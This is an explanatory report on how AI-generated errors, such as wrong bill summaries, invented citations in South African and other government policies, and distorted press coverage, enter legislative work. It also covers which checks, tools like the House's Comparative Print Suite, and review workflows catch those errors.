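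Legislators normally rely on a briefing from someone who has read the bill instead of reading it themselves. If the writer has worked only from a chatbot's summary, nobody in the office has read the text. Some legislators also ask chatbots directly instead of going through staff. Senator Tommy Tuberville told the Post that he asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. He can't easily check a statute while driving. He compared using ChatGPT to talking to an expert, but admitted that he can't know whether its answers are completely correct.

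A mistake in a sponsor's summary of an amendment can reach every other office, because the House Committee on Rules publishes lists of amendments with short summaries "derived from information provided by sponsors". Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 defense bill with the committee, according to Burke. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 69 hours. An amendment's opponents and the committee staff who cover its subject are the most likely to read its text.

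McQue reports that lobbyists and state legislators use AI transcripts of hearings posted on YouTube to track hundreds of bills across committees and states. If the software transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", the wrong number may go into an alert to a client. The client would have to watch the video to find the mistake, but people pay for such services so that they don't have to. Services that track written bills also depend on where they get the text. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*, about a House hearing on legislative data, argues that AI complicates old problems with access to this data and further undermines trust in institutions.

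Public comments on proposed rules could carry errors too. According to the Brennan Center, Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio predicted in April 2023 that commenters would use more sophisticated methods and agencies would try to respond, an "arms race" that could lead to "robotic rulemaking". Some agencies already sort comments with models. If a model-written comment cited a nonexistent study and the agency's model left the citation out of its summary, staff would read about the study's findings without a citation to check. An agency lawyer would probably ask for the study if the final rule relied on it, but perhaps not if the finding only added to a general impression that the rule was costly.

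### An AI-written report of a hearing

The hearing at which Karen Donfried discussed AI bill summaries shows what a machine-written news report can leave out. She told the committee that less than 3 percent of the summaries in the Congressional Research Service's trial met its standards. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) gives that result in its headline and describes the lawmakers as "stunned".

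Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026), which carries a notice that AI wrote it, doesn't mention the result. It also places the hearing before a subcommittee, although the Committee on House Administration calls it a full committee hearing. It includes Donfried's remark that AI isn't doing the job of her staff, so a careful reader would get the right general idea. But its only success rate is 97 percent, which is the share of bills reaching the House or Senate floor that get a CRS summary. A lobbyist skimming it to learn how well AI summarizes bills could easily mistake that number for the answer.

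The notice warns that AI makes mistakes and refers readers to the video of the full meeting. Few people will watch it, because that takes far longer than reading the article. Human reporters make mistakes too. FedScoop, for example, apparently got the length of the trial wrong.

### How one person's remark became a fact

Politico interviewed eight current and former officials for its August 2026 article on AI-written bills, but the remark that fixing such bills takes longer than starting over came from one unnamed adviser to the House drafting office.

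Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) still attributed the observation to one person, but described that person as an adviser to congressional offices. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* credited one of Politico's anonymous staffers. The change is small, but a staffer who drafts bills and an outside adviser would know different things about the office's workload. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* credited "Politico's sources", which suggests that several people independently made the same observation.

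Other versions left out the speaker and stated the claim as fact. The Next Web did this in the summary under its headline, though it named the adviser as the source in the body of the article. The Swedish journalist Staunstrup (2026) did it in the opening paragraph of *Skrämmande*, right after a sentence citing congressional employees. Begeek went further, telling French readers in the headline of *L’IA rédige des lois au Congrès, mais les juristes doivent tout reprendre* (2026) that the lawyers have to redo everything. TaxProf Blog softened the claim, writing that fixing the drafts takes "perhaps" more time than starting over.

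The claim then reached a database of AI incidents that researchers might use. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the database, which draws on news articles. OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* states the adviser's claim as fact, in a paragraph marked "[AI generated]". Another paragraph with the same mark classifies the matter as an incident because the errors "have directly led to harm". But part of that harm, the "risk of lawsuits" and "potential unintended legal consequences", has not happened yet. The page carries a note that its contents shouldn't be reported as the OECD's official views, but a footnote citing the OECD still looks authoritative. Anyone who counts the incidents in the database will include this one, which rests on the account of a few mostly anonymous people.

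The bylined articles had already changed the speaker or dropped the attribution, so those errors did not require AI. Engadget also combined two facts into a false claim. A staff group in the drafting office is evaluating Microsoft Copilot, and the office separately uses the Comparative Print Suite, software that shows how a bill would change existing law. Engadget wrote that a working group had developed the Suite, and presented it as part of the office's response to AI drafts. But in April 2025, 16 months before Politico's article, Burke had described the Suite as already in use.

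### The 72 percent rise

Burke reported a 72 percent rise in requests for the first 60 days of a new Congress, but some coverage left out the time limit. He had presented the rise as part of a longer trend, in which bills introduced in the House had grown from 6,536 in 2015–2016 to 10,564 in 2023–2024. He didn't attribute any of the increase to AI.

Gizmodo's subheading says that requests "in 2025" were up 72 percent from the same period in 2023, and the article never mentions the 60 days. Most readers would assume the figure covers the whole year and, given the article's subject, blame AI for the rise. A 72 percent rise over the first 13 months would have meant about 37,800 requests, but the actual rise was 5.7 percent. The lower figure was in Burke's March 2026 testimony, five months before the coverage, and The Next Web found it there.

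### The summary that said "Claude responded"

In June 2026 one of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff copied a chatbot's answer into the public record, in the summary of an amendment her office submitted to the annual defense bill. The summary began "increasing example specific factors", followed by a reference to another bill, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:".

The text was garbled, but nobody has shown that it misstated the amendment or that anyone relied on it. Raw Story reports that Luna first wrote that her staff had "used AI to correct a draft text and didn't edit". She later deleted a post about the incident and replaced it with one saying the office had used the chatbot only for the summary. She said she had told her staff to double-check their work. According to the Post, using AI for the summary broke no House rule. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments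 to the bill, *H.R. 8800*, describes several of Luna's proposals in ordinary English, but it isn't clear whether the one with the garbled summary is among them.

People noticed the mistake because it made no sense. If the staff member had deleted the first line, and the rest had wrongly said that the amendment covered all contractors instead of only large ones, the summary would have looked like hundreds of others on the list.

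### Policies with invented references

South Africa's case did more damage. On April 10, 2026, its communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment after the Cabinet had approved it. According to ITWeb, the news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says at least 10 percent of the draft's academic references were invented.

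The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on April 26. The government news agency SAnews quotes him in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) as saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". In the statement reproduced by Fasken (2026), another law firm, he said the most plausible explanation was that nobody had verified the AI citations. A few days later the department was more definite and blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools", according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026).

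Someone could have checked the references when an official added them, when the department reviewed the draft, or before the Cabinet approved it. Malatsi's explanation is in the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. A minister can't be expected to look up every journal article in a policy, but he could reasonably have expected the department to do it. A few searches would have exposed the problem.

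The department suspended two officials. Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced that a committee would question the department about the withdrawal and about "consequence management". By then the department believed it had traced where the false references may have entered the process, and it planned an outside expert panel and new internal controls on AI, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June. A new draft is due before the Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, as van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. The consultation will therefore restart at least nine months after it should have ended in June 2026.

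People commenting on the draft policy could not check the evidence for claims that relied on invented references. Those references don't prove that the policy's proposals were bad, since its drafters may have chosen the proposals before looking for support.

Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that News24 also found made-up references in a Cabinet-approved white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, and that the Department of Home Affairs moved to suspend two officials. TechCentral (2026) notes that the two cases raise questions about how widely South African policymakers use AI without checking its output. Both documents got past the Cabinet before News24 found the problem, so other policies may contain similar errors that journalists have not yet looked for.

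Similar cases have occurred elsewhere. In 2025 the Norwegian city of Tromsø paused a plan to close schools after journalists found that a report supporting it cited works that don't exist. In Alaska, the state education commissioner used AI to help draft a 2024 resolution on restricting phones in schools. The Alaska Beacon, a news site, found that four of its six references were to nonexistent studies. The commissioner said she had sent corrected references to the state education board before it voted, but some errors remained in the version she said the board had adopted.

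Invented references have also reached expert testimony. When opponents challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, the state submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception. He had used GPT-4o to help write it, and the challengers' lawyers noticed that it cited two articles that don't exist. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one, but she declined to block the law at that stage of the case.

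A reader can find all of these errors by searching for a title. That search could miss a policy paper that cites a real study for something the study didn't find, so these cases probably understate how often AI errors get into government documents.

### How small error rates add up

A briefing contains many statements, so it can easily have an error even if each statement is very likely to be right. If each of 30 statements has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

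$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{30} = 1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

or 45 percent. The 2 percent is an example rather than a measured rate. The table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Chance that each statement is wrong | 10 statements | 30 statements | 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors often have a common cause. If a model works from an outdated version of a bill, it may get the deadline, the penalty and the definition wrong together. If the 30 statements fell into ten groups of three, each either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of a flawed briefing would fall to 18 percent at the same 2 percent error rate, but a flawed briefing would have at least three errors. If all 30 statements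 were right or wrong together, the chance would be only 2 percent.

However the errors cluster, the average is 0.6 per briefing (30 × 0.02), so an office that reads five such briefings a week should expect about three errors. Many will be harmless. A wrong committee name rarely affects a decision, but a missing exemption can lead an office to oppose a bill it would otherwise support.

### Do AI summaries change readers' views?

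No published experiment appears to have tested whether an inaccurate AI summary of a bill changes what readers think of the bill. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with deliberately slanted models. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with an assistant that suggested text favoring one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved toward it.

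Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied decisions closer to policy in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. About 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed little-known political topics with a chatbot and decided how to divide public money among services such as education and public safety. People who talked with a biased chatbot tended to move toward its position, even when that position went against their own party's.

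These results make it plausible that a slanted summary could influence a reader who knows little about a bill. But the researchers instructed their models to favor a side, while the errors in an ordinary summary may not consistently favor any side. The participants were also members of the public answering study questions, whereas a legislator hears from party leaders, lobbyists and constituents, any of whom may correct a false impression or have more influence than the summary.

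A more direct experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give half the participants the fluent but wrong summary of the lead-testing bill from the section on bill summaries, and the other half the accurate one. They could then ask everyone whether a town that supplies 200 households has to test its water and whether they support the bill. If the participants were legislative staff who were free to open the bill, the experiment would also show how many of them open it.

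### Effects on votes and laws

There is no known case in which an AI error changed a legislator's vote, or in which an AI error in a summary or reference entered an enacted law. South Africa's AI policy was a draft. The Cabinet had approved the country's immigration white paper, but it was a policy statement rather than a law.

The Alaska resolution is the closest example of false references affecting a policy decision, since a public body voted for a document that contained them. But the resolution only directed the education department to write a model policy, and board members may have wanted to restrict phones regardless of the studies. Showing an effect would require evidence that the false studies persuaded at least one member whose vote decided the result.

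Chatbot answers reach people who write laws. Representative Mike Flood told the Post that while working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, he asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. The Post didn't report that the answer was wrong, but an error would have been hard to trace, because a bill doesn't list what its sponsors read, and a legislator's conversation with a chatbot normally stays private.

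## Which checks catch the errors, and what do they cost?

The quickest checks catch the most obvious errors. Software can confirm in seconds that a cited section exists, but finding a missing exception usually takes someone who has read the bill. An office therefore needs several checks, which together can use up the time the model saved. The evidence comes from official reports on a tool used in the US House, a few controlled tests of models as graders, and legislatures' own rules. No one seems to have published a study that planted errors in AI summaries of laws and counted how many reviewers found.

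### Matching the check to the error

The invented deposit bill from the first section gives landlords with ten or more units 30 days to return a deposit, or 60 if they have documented damage. Here is how six checks would handle mistakes about it:

| Check | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up each cited section | A citation to section 40 of a bill with 12 sections | A citation to section 4, which exists but deals with record-keeping |
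| Matching quotations to the official text | "Within 45 days", quoted from an older version | An exact quotation that stops just before the exception |
| Comparing each claim with its source | "All landlords", when the bill covers only those with ten or more units | The 60-day rule, if the summary never mentions it |
| Going through the bill provision by provision | The missing 60-day rule | A conflict with another statute |
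| Comparing versions | A deadline that a committee has shortened | A mistake about text that never changed |
| Review by a subject expert | A conflict with another statute | Anything the expert doesn't have time to read |

A program can check citations by comparing the section numbers in a summary with a list of real ones. If the list is incomplete, real provisions look invented, as happened in the test with two versions of one country's legal registry. Someone should therefore look up a flagged section before calling it invented.

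A lookup can't detect when a model cites a real provision whose conditions the facts don't meet. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for AI used in court work, classes this error as "statutory misapplication", separately from hallucination.

Quotations can be checked only if the draft contains some, so the user should ask the model to support each claim with a few exact words and a section number. Software can then search the official text for those words, ignoring differences in spacing. This would have caught the outdated wording that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes returned in the test by Blair-Stanek and colleagues.

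To test a claim, a reader opens the cited section and checks whether it supports every part. This takes longer when a sentence contains several claims. For "landlords must return deposits within 30 days", the reader has to check who has the duty, whether it is mandatory, and when the 30-day limit applies.

To find omissions, a reviewer has to work from the bill to the summary, using a checklist that names each threshold, exception, penalty and date. A list of sections isn't enough, because a summary can mention section 3 but leave out the exception in section 3(b). A short summary will omit some items on purpose, but the writer should know which ones.

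### The Comparative Print Suite

Since 1929 the House has required its committees to show how each bill they report would change existing law. For a large bill, staff could spend weeks applying thousands of amendments by hand. The Comparative Print Suite, which the House released to members and staff in October 2022, automates much of this work.

The software described in *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) finds phrases such as "is amended" and splits each amendment into a citation and an instruction. It translates both into commands, using a grammar that its developers wrote after studying 284,094 amending phrases from older bills. It then retrieves the cited law as it stood on the bill's date, makes the change, and shows the result with deleted and inserted words marked.

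The invented Clean Harbors Act amendment strikes "50" and inserts "15" without saying what the numbers measure. The Suite would show them in their full sentence, such as "a facility with ~~50~~ 15 or more employees". If "50" appeared twice in the section, the Suite would issue a warning or an error, because a drafter who wants to change every occurrence normally writes "each place it appears".

The developers ran the software on the bills of the 2021–2022 Congress:

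| Result | Amending phrases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change completed | 134,254 | 69.2% |
| Cited law not found | 23,976 | 12.3% |
| Law found, but the change failed | 21,905 | 11.3% |
| Citation or instruction not parsed | 10,670 | 5.5% |
| Not accounted for | 3,346 | 1.7% |

At that rate, a bill with 48 amending provisions would leave about 15 for a person to work out. One 14-page bill that the House used to demonstrate the system had 48, affecting five laws.

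An error notice can appear even when the drafter hasn't made a mistake. The Clerk of the House's *Comparative Print Project* (2020) lists three other possible reasons: the database of current law has a gap, the software doesn't support the instruction, or Congress has already made the change. Most of the "not found" results came from laws missing from the database. The figures are several years old, and the House has kept working on the system since.

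Hershowitz told Politico that the Suite has "no hallucinations", according to The Next Web. That is true in the sense that it doesn't make up text to fill a gap, but it can still carry out a mistaken instruction. If a bill cites the wrong section, and that section contains the words to be struck, the Suite will make the wrong change. Someone who reads the result may notice, because the new words will be in a sentence about something else. The 69 percent is a completion rate, and the developers didn't report how many of the completed changes were correct.

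Chatbots usually answer even when they lack the relevant law, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, measured how often chatbots gave wrong legal answers with high confidence. The rate was 6.7 percent for ChatGPT, 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 31.7 percent for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied rules the legislature had since amended, while rating its own confidence at an average of 9.1 out of 10. Telling a chatbot to reply "not found" when it doesn't have the text probably helps, but it is less dependable than using software that stops when a search fails.

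Staff who use the Suite still need to read the bill, because a display of changes to existing law leaves out the bill's free-standing provisions. The Clerk's office added a viewer for the whole bill because those provisions matter as much as the changes. According to the Clerk of the House's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), all House staff could compare two versions of a bill by July 2026, but only a little over 400 had access to the tool that shows changes to current law, which requires an online course. More than 70 Senate staff were using it in a pilot. The site is internal, so lobbyists and journalists have to use the comparisons in committee reports, which don't exist for most bills.

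### Structured text and rules as code

The Suite works better with structured text than with ordinary documents. XML, a common format for structured text, uses hidden labels to mark where each section, paragraph and heading begins. The House uses XML formats designed for legislation, including United States Legislative Markup. The labels let software find an entire amendment, or list every provision so a reviewer can check that the summary covers each one. They can also preserve information that plain text loses, such as which words a bill strikes out.

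Some governments also write rules as code, a program that takes the facts of a case and returns what the law requires. A good way to test a summary is to run the program on cases close to a threshold and compare the results with the summary. The table shows this test for the invented bill on testing water for lead and its fluent but wrong summary.

| Supplier | What the bill requires | What the summary implies |
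|---|---|---|
| 499 households | No tests | A test every year |
| 500 households, lead found in the last test | A test every year | A test every year |
| 500 households, no lead in the last two tests | A test every three years | A test every year |

Only the second supplier would get the right answer from the summary. Testing the case of exactly 500 households would also catch a summary that said "more than 500" instead of "500 or more".

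Code can't settle every question. The bill's penalty applies to a supplier that "knowingly" fails to test, and a person has to decide whether a supplier knew. The code may also be wrong about the law. If the same model writes both the summary and the code, it may make the same mistake in both, and the test will find no disagreement.

According to PSA Parliaments, a group of researchers who study legislatures, France's National Assembly has tools that model the fiscal and social effects of proposals and compare draft bills with existing law. Italy's parliament has piloted AI that checks whether amendments comply with constitutional and legal limits. A parliament could measure how many problems such a tool misses by running it on old amendments that courts or lawyers found to conflict with the law.

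### Using one model to grade another

Comparing every claim with its source is slow, and the evidence is mixed on whether a second model can do it instead.

In the Polish exam, Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. It still scored the three written judgments far higher than the official examiners did:

| Written judgment by | Examiners | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
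| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed when the examiners graded them but would have passed comfortably on GPT-4o's grades. The examiners scored GPT-4.1 higher than Bielik by 29 points, while GPT-4o's scores for the two were only three points apart. The two sets of grades were closer on language and style, so GPT-4o mainly missed legal errors, the kind a legislative office would most want it to find.

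On the other hand, *Judge AI* (2026) cites research in which models' grades for law school work had a correlation as strong as 0.93 with professors' grades. But correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a grader who gave every student 50 points too many could have a perfect correlation with the professor. Even the scores in the table above have a correlation of about 0.80, although three papers are too few for that number to mean much.

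Models seem to check text more reliably when given a checklist. When Virgolin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check answers about the AI Act for specific required points, a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled judgments. GPT-5.4 is also newer than GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference. An office that uses a model as a checker should probably ask it "Does this summary say that suppliers with fewer than 500 households are exempt?" instead of "Is this summary accurate?"

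How the grader combines scores also matters. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small, inexpensive models write contract clauses, then graded each clause on nine qualities from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (dangerous). They took the worst of the nine scores as the final grade:

$$R_{\text{final}} = \max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_9)$$

Each clause's final grade is its worst score, so a clause with eight scores of 1 and one score of 5 gets a 5, even though its average is 1.4. About 59 percent of the clauses were at level 3 or 4, which meant they needed legal review or correction. A panel of three models did the grading and people reviewed about a tenth of the results, so these grades depend partly on how well models judge legal text. The worst-score rule would suit bills too, since good formatting doesn't make up for amending the wrong section.

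A second model can also flag the claims a person should check first. Suppose a summary makes 30 claims, two of them wrong, and the checker flags 80 percent of wrong claims and 10 percent of correct ones. A person would then have four or five claims to examine, on average, instead of 30. But if the checker's misses are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that it misses at least one of the two wrong claims. These rates are invented, and an office would have to measure its own checker's rates before relying on it.

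### Do human reviewers notice?

Most AI policies rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, but automation bias makes people likely to miss some of them. Most of the research on this bias comes from other fields. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes two older reviews. One covered aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. The other dealt mainly with software that advises doctors, and found that relying on it too much can lead people to adopt wrong judgments.

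Legislative staff probably have the same problem, since they are often busy and little in a model's prose prompts them to slow down. The Polish examiners at first found the AI judgments convincing and saw how weak the reasoning was only when they read closely. This suggests that close reading can catch weak reasoning, but the examiners were experts who had set aside time to grade an exam, and a staffer with ten bills to summarize in a morning has much less time.

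Reviewers may do better if accepting a claim takes some effort. At the housing department, only staff who rejected the AI's proposed deletions had to explain why. An office could instead require reviewers to cite the subsection that supports each claim before they approve it.

It could also test its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose someone secretly adds ten mistakes to a batch of summaries, such as a missing exception or a changed date. If a reviewer finds eight of them along with four real mistakes, her detection rate is about 80 percent, and the estimated number of real mistakes in the batch is

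$$\frac{4}{0.8} = 5$$

so about one probably remains. With only ten planted errors this is a rough estimate, since her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. It will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. And someone has to remove all ten before the summaries go out.

### Splitting the work into steps

Choosing which bills to summarize is one of the first steps in summary writing that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) hopes to hand to AI. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that a tool could show analysts which bills are heading to the floor.

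Predicting which bills will reach the floor is a low-risk place to start, because a wrong prediction delays a summary but doesn't add errors to it. It may not save much time, though. If a summary takes 180 minutes, including five to choose the bill, automating the choice would let analysts write only about 3 percent more summaries. According to FedScoop, Donfried said CRS mostly needs help with summaries of bills that don't reach the floor, and a better list of floor bills wouldn't help analysts write those.

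Having a model extract dates, penalties and definitions for an analyst to check might save more. In the Polish study, GPT-4.1 was much better at extracting details from cases than at writing a judgment. Separate steps also make errors easier to count. If CRS counted the errors at each step, it could keep using a model to find effective dates if it did that reliably, even if it was bad at explaining what the bill would change.

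How accurate a model must be depends on how its output is used. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson criticized the Library of Congress for applying a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing". She said that no AI system can meet it, so an expensive platform would go unused. The Library believed that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could not accept a single hallucination or bad citation. That is a reasonable goal for what CRS publishes, but a first draft can contain mistakes if an analyst can find and fix them quickly enough.

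### The time test

An AI draft saves effort only if

$$\text{prompting} + \text{checking} + \text{fixing} < \text{writing}$$

where "writing" includes everything it takes to do the job without AI. The minutes below are invented, for a two-page summary of a moderately long bill.

| Task | Without AI | With a usable draft | With an unusable draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the bill | 60 | 60 | 60 |
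| Prompting | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Checking | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Fixing | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 140 | 235 |

A usable draft saves 40 minutes. An unusable one costs an extra 55, because the analyst checks it, gives up and writes her own. With these numbers, using the model saves time on average as long as fewer than about 42 percent of drafts are unusable:

$$40(1-q) > 55q, \qquad q < \frac{40}{95} \approx 0.42$$

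The CRS trial doesn't show whether its models would have passed this test, because CRS didn't report how many of the rejected summaries an analyst could have fixed in 25 minutes.

Reading the bill takes an hour in all three columns. An analyst who skipped it would appear to save 100 minutes but would have no good way to find the exceptions the model left out. Some of the reported time savings from AI may come from skipping this step.

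The test also has to count the time of everyone who works on the bill. If a chatbot saves a staffer three hours but adds four hours of work for a lawyer in the drafting office, the staffer will honestly report that AI saved time. This would explain how staffers can find the tools useful while an adviser to the office says that AI drafts take longer to fix than to write from scratch. Nobody has published timings that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

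A single anecdote from the pilot of the Comparative Print Suite is more promising. A committee lawyer had spent about 45 minutes preparing a comparison by hand, and the software produced it in 10 seconds. Even if checking the result took 15 minutes, the lawyer would save about half an hour.

### A workflow for a two-page summary

An analyst in a House office could combine these checks as follows:

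1. She downloads the bill from Congress.gov, in a structured format if possible, and records its number, version and date. Because Congress.gov can be several days behind, she asks the committee whether a newer text exists.
2. She runs a comparative print to see the changes inside existing law, and works out by hand any change that the software couldn't place.
3. She reads the bill and lists its definitions, thresholds, duties, exceptions, penalties, funding and dates. Doing this before she sees a draft keeps the model from influencing her view of what matters.
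4. She gives the model the bill, the comparative print and the office's style rules. She asks for a section number and a short quotation to support each claim, and for "not in the text" wherever the documents don't answer a question.
5. She uses software to look up every citation and match every quotation.
6. A colleague compares the claims with their sources. Another model can suggest which to examine first, but the colleague opens the source for every number, deadline, exception and penalty.
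7. The analyst compares the draft with her list and decides which items to leave out.
8. A subject expert reads the corrected draft alongside the comparative print, looking for conflicts with other laws, unrealistic claims about the bill's effects, and slanted wording.
9. On the day of release, the analyst checks again for a newer version. A named person signs off, and the summary states which version it describes. The office keeps the request, the original draft and the corrections.

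The saved corrections show which kinds of mistakes the model makes most often, so the office can concentrate on those. The office could reasonably skip the reviews by the colleague and the expert for an internal note that only helps a staffer decide whether to read the bill, but a summary that goes to every member before a vote needs both.

### What legislatures require

Legislatures' rules generally require a person to be responsible for AI output but say less about what that person has to check. The Committee on House Administration (2024) published five "guardrails" for the House, which call for human decision-making, clear policies, testing before and after a tool goes into use, openness and staff training. They don't tell a reviewer to look for missing exceptions or confirm the version of a bill. The committee asks for clear communication about how the House uses AI, what data the AI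 processes and how the House protects privacy and security. For drafting legislation, it says only that there should be "considerations for disclosing" AI's role. The document discloses that its writers used an AI tool to work on its clarity.

The House adopted a formal AI policy later that year. It defines permitted and prohibited uses and is subject to review at least once a year, according to a report by the Committee on House Administration. The policy isn't public, but the Washington Post described the current guidance in an article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer. The guidance bars staff from giving a chatbot constituents' information, making deepfakes, or using AI for personnel decisions or to finalize legislation. In theory, staff who break the rules can lose access to AI tools or their jobs. The sign-off in the workflow would satisfy the ban on letting AI finalize a bill, even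 if the person signing off only glanced at the text.

Official approval of a chatbot can also lead staff to trust its summaries too much, because approval to handle sensitive data doesn't show that a tool will summarize a tax bill correctly. The Senate, for example, has approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for official Senate data, under a system that sorts tools by how sensitive the data is, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

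In its December 2024 guidelines, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organization of 183 national parliaments, recommends starting with small pilots that have clear benefits and manageable risks (IPU, 2024). Its *Risks and challenges for parliaments* is closer to the workflow above. It says that experts must validate AI output, that the whole system must be auditable, and that parliaments should set rules for disclosing AI's role in legislative work. It also advises extreme caution about putting AI into core legislative systems.

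The IPU's guidelines on human oversight distinguish between having a person mediate every decision an AI system makes and having a person monitor the system as it runs. The IPU acknowledges that the stricter first approach isn't always feasible for large volumes of work. The choice affects the Italian Senate's plan to offer AI summaries of bills on its website, described in the IPU's *Document summarization for enhanced accessibility and comprehension* (2024). An expert could approve every summary if the Senate prepared one per bill in advance, but nobody could check a summary before it was read if software wrote a new one for each visitor. The IPU also wants parliaments to name someone with the authority to shut down a system that doesn't meet their standards.

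Some offices have added their own rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to improve their work but not to generate final products, and must take training. Her office also runs unannounced spot checks, which cost little but can easily miss occasional problems. If five of an office's 50 memos broke the rules, checking five at random would have about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one.
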